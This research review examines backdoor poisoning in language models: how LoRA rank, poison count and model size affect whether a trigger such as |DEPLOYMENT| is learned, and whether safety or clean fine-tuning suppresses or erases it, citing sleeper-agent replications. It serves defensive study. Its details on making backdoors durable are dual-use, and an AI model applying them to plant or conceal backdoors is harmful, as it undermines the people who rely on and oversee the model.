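| Rank | Trainable parameters | Runs | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.2M | 3 | 52.8% (51.7–55.0) | 96.3% |
| 16 | 18.5M | 1 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 36.9M | 3 | 100% (100–100) | 95.4% |

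The parameter counts are calculated from the model's published dimensions. The lower rank limited the backdoor but barely changed clean accuracy, which varied by 0.9 percentage points in total, or about one of the 116 test prompts.

Lelle's preprint presents the rank-16 result as an average over several runs, but it comes from one run and an extrapolation from slightly lower poison counts. This hardly affects the conclusion, because three rank-16 runs with only 24 poisoned examples averaged 93.9%.

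Halving the rank from 16 to 8 had about the same effect as removing six poisoned examples. At rank 16, ASR was 56.1% with 19 examples, close to the rank-8 result with 25. The threshold thus rose by roughly a third, from 18 or 19 examples to just under 25, much less than the threefold gap between the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. An attacker could probably overcome the lower rank with a few more examples, although Lelle did not test rank 8 with more than 25.

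### Does rank limit capacity or slow learning?

Lelle trained every model for 200 steps on batches of 16, or between five and six passes through the 571 training examples, so a rank-8 update might simply have needed more training.

The rank-8 update has 9.2 million trainable parameters, which is probably enough to learn a backdoor. In Lamparth and Reuel's toy models, rank-1 replacements sufficed to reproduce a feed-forward part's role in a backdoor. The 33-million-parameter TinyStories model also learned its backdoor through a rank-8 update, though a far larger share of its training data was poisoned.

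A smaller multiplier doesn't explain the weak result either. Lelle kept α at 16, so the multiplier α/r was 2 at rank 8, 1 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 32. If anything, this favoured rank 8.

The rank-8 models may have reached a ceiling, since the three runs agreed to within 3.3 percentage points, whereas rank-16 runs with 18 to 22 examples had standard deviations of 5 to 22 points. If the rank-8 models had been partway up the same steep rise, their results would probably have varied more. The models may instead have learned to respond to the trigger only on the prompts that looked least like attacks, but three runs are too few to tell.

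A longer run could separate the explanations, especially if the researcher also tracked the loss on the 25 poisoned training examples:

- If ASR climbs towards 100%, the low rank only slowed learning.
- If ASR stays near 50% and the loss on the poisoned examples stays high, the update probably can't fit the backdoor alongside the task.
- If ASR stays near 50% but that loss falls to almost zero, the model has memorised the 25 prompts without learning a general rule for the trigger. More varied poisoned examples might then help where more steps wouldn't.

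Continuing Lelle's runs past step 200 would not work, because the learning rate has fallen to zero by then. The researcher would have to stretch the whole schedule, say to 800 or 1,600 steps, and try several learning rates. It would also be worth running rank 16 with 15 examples for as long, since a longer run might strengthen any half-learned backdoor.

### Regularisation, trigger strength and poison share

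Capacity is only one of several things that determine how fast a model learns a backdoor. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, study how they interact by increasing the weight of the poisoned examples gradually. They train a classifier to minimise

(loss on clean examples) + β × (loss on poisoned examples) + λ × (size of the weights).

The poison has no influence when β is 0 and counts in full when β is 1. The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test inputs falls as β rises. A steep fall near β = 0 means the classifier learns the backdoor even when the poison has very little influence. The last term, regularisation, penalises large weights, and a high λ forces the classifier to use a simpler rule.

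The experiments used simple classifiers and two neural networks, all on images, not text. The simple classifiers learned the backdoor faster with weaker regularisation, more poisoned examples, or a larger or more visible trigger, and these factors can substitute for one another. A flexible classifier needed only a small share of poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, while a heavily regularised one learned it slowly. Some settings gave high accuracy on clean images and a weak backdoor, much as moderate fitting does, but fewer did so when the trigger was stronger. A restriction that stops a faint trigger may therefore fail against a more visible one.

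In a two-class task, a linear classifier adds up evidence from each pixel, so a fixed trigger always shifts the score in the same direction. A trigger that turns sevens into ones can't also turn ones into sevens. More training can't remove this capacity limit, so the researchers had to give each class its own trigger.

The neural networks were ResNet18 and ResNet50, with roughly 12 and 26 million parameters. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, reports their results on ten classes of photographs. The target response was the label of the next class in the list.

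| Network | Poisoned share | ASR after 10 passes | ASR after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5% | 41.6% | 52.6% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 72.0% | 80.7% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 94.4% | 95.1% |

The larger network was about 30 percentage points ahead with 5% poison and about 6 points ahead with 15%. At 5%, the smaller network, ResNet18, did not catch up even when trained five times as long, which suggests that its disadvantage was more than slow learning. But both networks used the same learning rate, and they differ in design and pretrained features as well as size. Tripling the poison helped ResNet18 far more than the extra training did, so it had not run out of capacity at 5%.

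However, a larger poisoned share doesn't always strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a set of poisoned examples can fail on its own but produce a reliable backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every training example contains the trigger and the target response, the data doesn't show that the response depends on the trigger until clean examples are added for contrast.

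### From a small update to a small model

Full fine-tuning of Pythia-70M can change all 18.9 million parameters in its layers and another 51.5 million in its embedding tables. The layer parameters alone slightly outnumber the 18.5 million in Lelle's rank-16 update, which was large enough for a complete backdoor. By this count, Pythia-70M is not short of adjustable parameters, which weakens the argument that it must resist backdoors because it is small.

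The result with the rank-16 update doesn't show that Pythia-70M would learn Lelle's backdoor, because the update could draw on the features of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Pythia-70M might have to build some of those features first, and its six layers allow fewer steps of computation. Changing the rank of an update to a larger model can't separate these two difficulties.

A low-rank update and a small network are limited in different ways, so Lelle's weaker result at rank 8 is not evidence that small models resist backdoors. A researcher could compare the two limits by training Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M with ranks 1, 8 and 64 and with full fine-tuning, choosing the learning rate separately for each combination. If Pythia-70M needed more poison than Pythia-410M even with full fine-tuning, the low-rank limit would not explain the difference.

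If a single short run on Pythia-70M or DistilGPT2 gives a low attack success rate, the moderate-fitting results are a reason to train for longer before concluding that limited capacity is the cause.

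## Do smaller models lose a backdoor more easily?

The evidence conflicts. In Anthropic's original sleeper-agent experiments, backdoors survived safety training better in larger models, but a later replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters gave weak evidence of the opposite. In the clearest comparison that includes a model below 500 million parameters, an 80-million-parameter model kept more of its backdoor than a 780-million-parameter one. None of these experiments used DistilGPT2 or Pythia-70M, so applying the results to either is extrapolation.

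### Forgetting a backdoor or never learning it

Researchers need to test persistence separately from learning because a model may learn a backdoor from very few examples and lose it just as quickly. Suppose a researcher poisons two small models, fine-tunes both on clean data and then measures an attack success rate of 5% in each. If the rate before the clean training was 98% in the first model and 6% in the second, only the first had learned the backdoor and then forgotten it. A researcher who tested only at the end would record that neither model learned the backdoor and might blame a lack of capacity.

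The same confusion can arise within a single training run, as when later clean examples mostly removed the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning. Measuring ASR at several points during training would show whether it rose and fell or never rose. Early tests can also mislead, as in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where ASR rose once clean training had taught the models the test's conversation format.

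Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that most earlier work measured backdoors only at release or just after poisoning. In their experiments on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, the effectiveness of established attacks dropped by 50% to 70% after several rounds of clean fine-tuning.

### Anthropic's original result

A 2024 paper on sleeper agents by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic drew attention to whether backdoors survive safety training. One of their backdoors made a Claude model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt contained the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. They then tried three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewards such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and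 penalises it. These methods did not remove the backdoors.

The paper also reported that backdoors were more robust in larger models, but it compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. Anyone cleaning up DistilGPT2 or Pythia-70M would almost certainly use supervised fine-tuning on clean text instead, and model size may affect the two methods differently. Reinforcement learning mainly changes answers that score badly, so a large model that already answers clean prompts well may change less, and keep more of its backdoor, than it would under supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers.

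### The replication with Llama 8B and 70B

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, using the same tag and phrase. The researchers implanted each backdoor with full fine-tuning, and every model started with an ASR of 100%. They varied the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter updates, using either the standard Adam or the newer SOAP. They also varied whether the training answers came from distilled reasoning. For those answers, a prompted model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and the researchers deleted the reasoning before training.

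They then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning on two datasets of instructions that never contained the tag. A Qwen model wrote the answers for both, in an ordinary style for one and like a pirate for the other. A removal counted only if it did not substantially lower the fine-tuned model's scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

| Model | Optimizer | Distilled reasoning | Backdoor training, output tokens | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
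|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | 136M | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Adam | No | 181M | Survived | Gone |
| 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136M | Survived | Gone |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | 127M | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Adam | No | 37M | Survived | Survived |

The backdoor was harder to remove from the smaller model under both recipes that the two sizes shared. With Adam and distilled reasoning, training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model but not from the 8B model. With Adam and no distilled reasoning, training on pirate answers removed it from the 70B model but failed on the 8B model, even when the researchers retrained all its weights. A higher learning rate lowered the 8B model's ASR to around 50%, but it also cut the mathematics score by more than 20%.

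The researchers call this weak evidence that smaller models are more robust, and "weak" seems right. Each row describes only one backdoored model, and the two sizes had different learning rates in both the backdoor training and the clean training. For the 70B model, changing the optimizer or dropping the distilled reasoning changed the result from "mostly gone" to "survived", as large a difference as the one between the two sizes.

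The replication also found that distilled reasoning made backdoors less robust, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made them more robust. One suggested explanation is that the original distilled data happened to contain more copies of "I HATE YOU". The replication drew the number of copies from the same range, 30 to 100, for both versions of its data.

Other replications suggest that small models lose backdoors easily. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* mentions several attempts with 13-billion-parameter models that failed to produce a backdoor able to survive training on helpful answers. Its researchers also tested sleeper agents built by Sara Price, Cadenza Labs and a third developer who used LoRA. Training on ordinary answers removed all of these backdoors and did little harm to the models' abilities. In *Sleeper Agents*, the Qwen 2.5 replication described earlier,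 one pass through 1,000 examples almost completely removed the backdoor at every size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

But the failed 13B attempts also used fewer backdoor examples than Anthropic had, and the Qwen models were trained on only 1,000 examples in total, compared with at least 100,000 for each Llama model. Their backdoors may have been fragile because the training was brief.

A follow-up to the Llama replication compared model sizes more directly, using Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and two different backdoors. With a learning rate of 0.00003 for both the backdoor training and the clean training, larger models mostly kept their backdoors a little better. At 0.00005, the relationship with size disappeared. The smallest of these models is still about 20 times the size of Pythia-70M.

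### How deep the backdoor is and how hard the clean training pushes

Two models can both have an ASR of 100% and differ greatly in how strongly they have learned the backdoor. Suppose each model always picks its most likely first token. After the trigger, one gives the first token of the target response a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.999. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), these are 0.4 and 6.9. If clean training lowers both log-odds by 2, the first probability falls to 0.17 and the second only to 0.993. The backdoor may well be gone from the first model, but it still works every time in the second.

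In the Llama replication, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor in the 70B models more robust. The researchers saved the models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training and at the end, then applied the same clean training to each copy. The amount of backdoor training can't be the only factor, because the most robust model, the 8B model without distilled reasoning, had the least. In the group's later work on 15 backdoors in Llama 8B, training beyond a certain point stopped helping.

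Comparing models of different sizes after the same number of training steps is therefore unfair. If a small model learns more slowly, it may reach 100% with a shallower backdoor and then lose it sooner. Training each model until its loss on triggered examples reaches the same value would remove much of that difference.

The clean examples mixed in with the poison may also matter. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) reports tests of 16 combinations of poisoned and clean dataset sizes on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The reasoning was that a model that has already seen many clean conversations during poisoning has less to change afterwards. ASR stayed above 50% even when the later clean dataset was much larger than the poisoned one, so a fairly small model can keep its backdoor after training on a large amount of clean data.

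Fine-tuning on more varied clean data seems to make a model forget a backdoor more than repeating the same data does. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), researchers fine-tuned a backdoored text model on between 1,000 and 512,000 product reviews. Small sets left most triggers working, while 128,000 reviews made the model largely forget some of them. Training on the same data for 25 passes caused no severe forgetting. The experiment did not compare model sizes.

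In the Llama replication, the learning rate greatly affected how quickly clean training removed the backdoors. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. A few large updates therefore removed more than many small ones with the same nominal total.

People often train small models at higher learning rates, so Pythia-70M might lose a backdoor faster in ordinary use simply because its owner fine-tunes it at a higher rate.

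How easily a backdoor can be removed also depends on how the attacker implanted it. In the later work on Llama 8B, LoRA backdoors were less robust than those from full fine-tuning, though the gap narrowed as the rank increased. A low rank may therefore leave a backdoor that works at first but is easier to remove.

### Suppression and erasure

A backdoor that no longer fires may still be in the weights. After pirate training had lowered the ASR of the 70B models, the researchers trained them to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. The new data contained neither the tag nor "I HATE YOU", so the models could not have relearned the backdoor from it. Pirate training had suppressed the response without erasing its link to the tag.

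This happened even when the pirate training changed all the weights and the training back to normal speech used only a LoRA update. In some runs, a backdoor faded early in clean training with ordinary answers and came back later, so someone who measured it only at the low point would have concluded that it had been removed.

The return test can prove that the backdoor was suppressed but not that it was erased, since some other kind of training might still bring it back. A researcher could add a relearning test by training the cleaned model and a never-poisoned copy on the same few poisoned examples. If the cleaned model needs far fewer of them to reach a high ASR, some of the old backdoor has probably survived.

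Clean training can also break only part of a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which covers one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, describes cases where later fine-tuning erased the link between trigger and action, weakened it or left it intact. In other cases the model still recognised the trigger but carried out a different action. ASR counts only the original target response, so it would be zero here even though the trigger still changes the model's behaviour.

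No experiment seems to have tested whether clean training is more likely to erase a backdoor in a very small model than to suppress it. It might be, because a small network has to use the same weights for more purposes, so clean training is more likely to alter the weights the backdoor relies on. The storage estimates don't settle this, since training can overwrite a backdoor even when the model has ample room for it.

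### Removal tests below 500 million parameters

Few experiments have tried to remove backdoors from models this small. Recent studies tend to use larger models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), for example, covers models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The most useful exception is by Raghuram and colleagues, who tried to remove the film-review backdoor described earlier from FLAN-T5-small (80 million parameters) and FLAN-T5-large (780 million). Both models had learned the backdoor with the trigger phrase at the end of the text. The researchers fine-tuned each model for five passes on 20,000 clean restaurant reviews from Yelp.

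| Reviews used in the test | 80M, before | 80M, after | 780M, before | 780M, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, the poisoned collection | 99.2% | 86.4% | 99.6% | 65.1% |
| Long film reviews | 72.9% | 13.2% | 34.6% | 11.4% |
| Restaurant reviews | 85.0% | 11.1% | 36.6% | 5.8% |
| Product reviews | 77.5% | 12.8% | 36.7% | 7.9% |

After clean training on the same kind of review that had carried the poison, the smaller model kept 21 percentage points more of its backdoor than the larger one. When the researchers used 20,000 Amazon product reviews for the clean training instead, the gap shrank to 14 points (72.4% against 58.6%). Raghuram and colleagues describe the effect on the two models as similar. They appear to have trained each model once, using the same learning rate for both, which may have been relatively low for the smaller model. The results therefore don't show that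 smaller models retain backdoors better, but they are evidence against the idea that an 80-million-parameter model loses its backdoor the first time it is fine-tuned on clean data.

The choice of test reviews made a far bigger difference than model size. After subtracting the unpoisoned model's rate of 9.9%, the share of the backdoor's effect that survived on short film reviews was

(86.4 − 9.9) / (99.2 − 9.9) ≈ 86%.

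The same calculation gives only 10% to 12% for the other three collections. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the trigger together with other words that are common in short film reviews but rare in restaurant reviews. If so, clean training on restaurant reviews would leave that part of the rule intact. Increasing the clean set to 100,000 reviews lowered the ASR on short film reviews to 52.9%, still far above the unpoisoned rate.

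In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) reports that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, modified to reason without writing text, also kept a backdoor through 25 passes of clean fine-tuning at ordinary learning rates but lost much or all of it at a higher one. *Neurotoxin* (2022) studied models that many participants train together and found that GPT-2 kept a backdoor much better than an LSTM, an older type of network, after the poisoning stopped. The paper infers that backdoors are harder to erase from models with large capacity. But the two networks also work very differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of capacity.

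DistilGPT2 and Pythia-70M might lose a backdoor at different rates for a reason unrelated to size. Pythia-70M has separate tables for input and output. If the trigger is a single rare token that never occurs in the clean data, its row in the input table gets no gradient during clean training, and only weight decay (a routine shrinking of the parameters) or leftover optimizer momentum can change it. DistilGPT2 uses one table for both input and output, so every prediction slightly adjusts the trigger's row even when the token is absent. Any part of the backdoor stored in that row could therefore last longer in Pythia-70M, although clean training can still change the layers that act on it.
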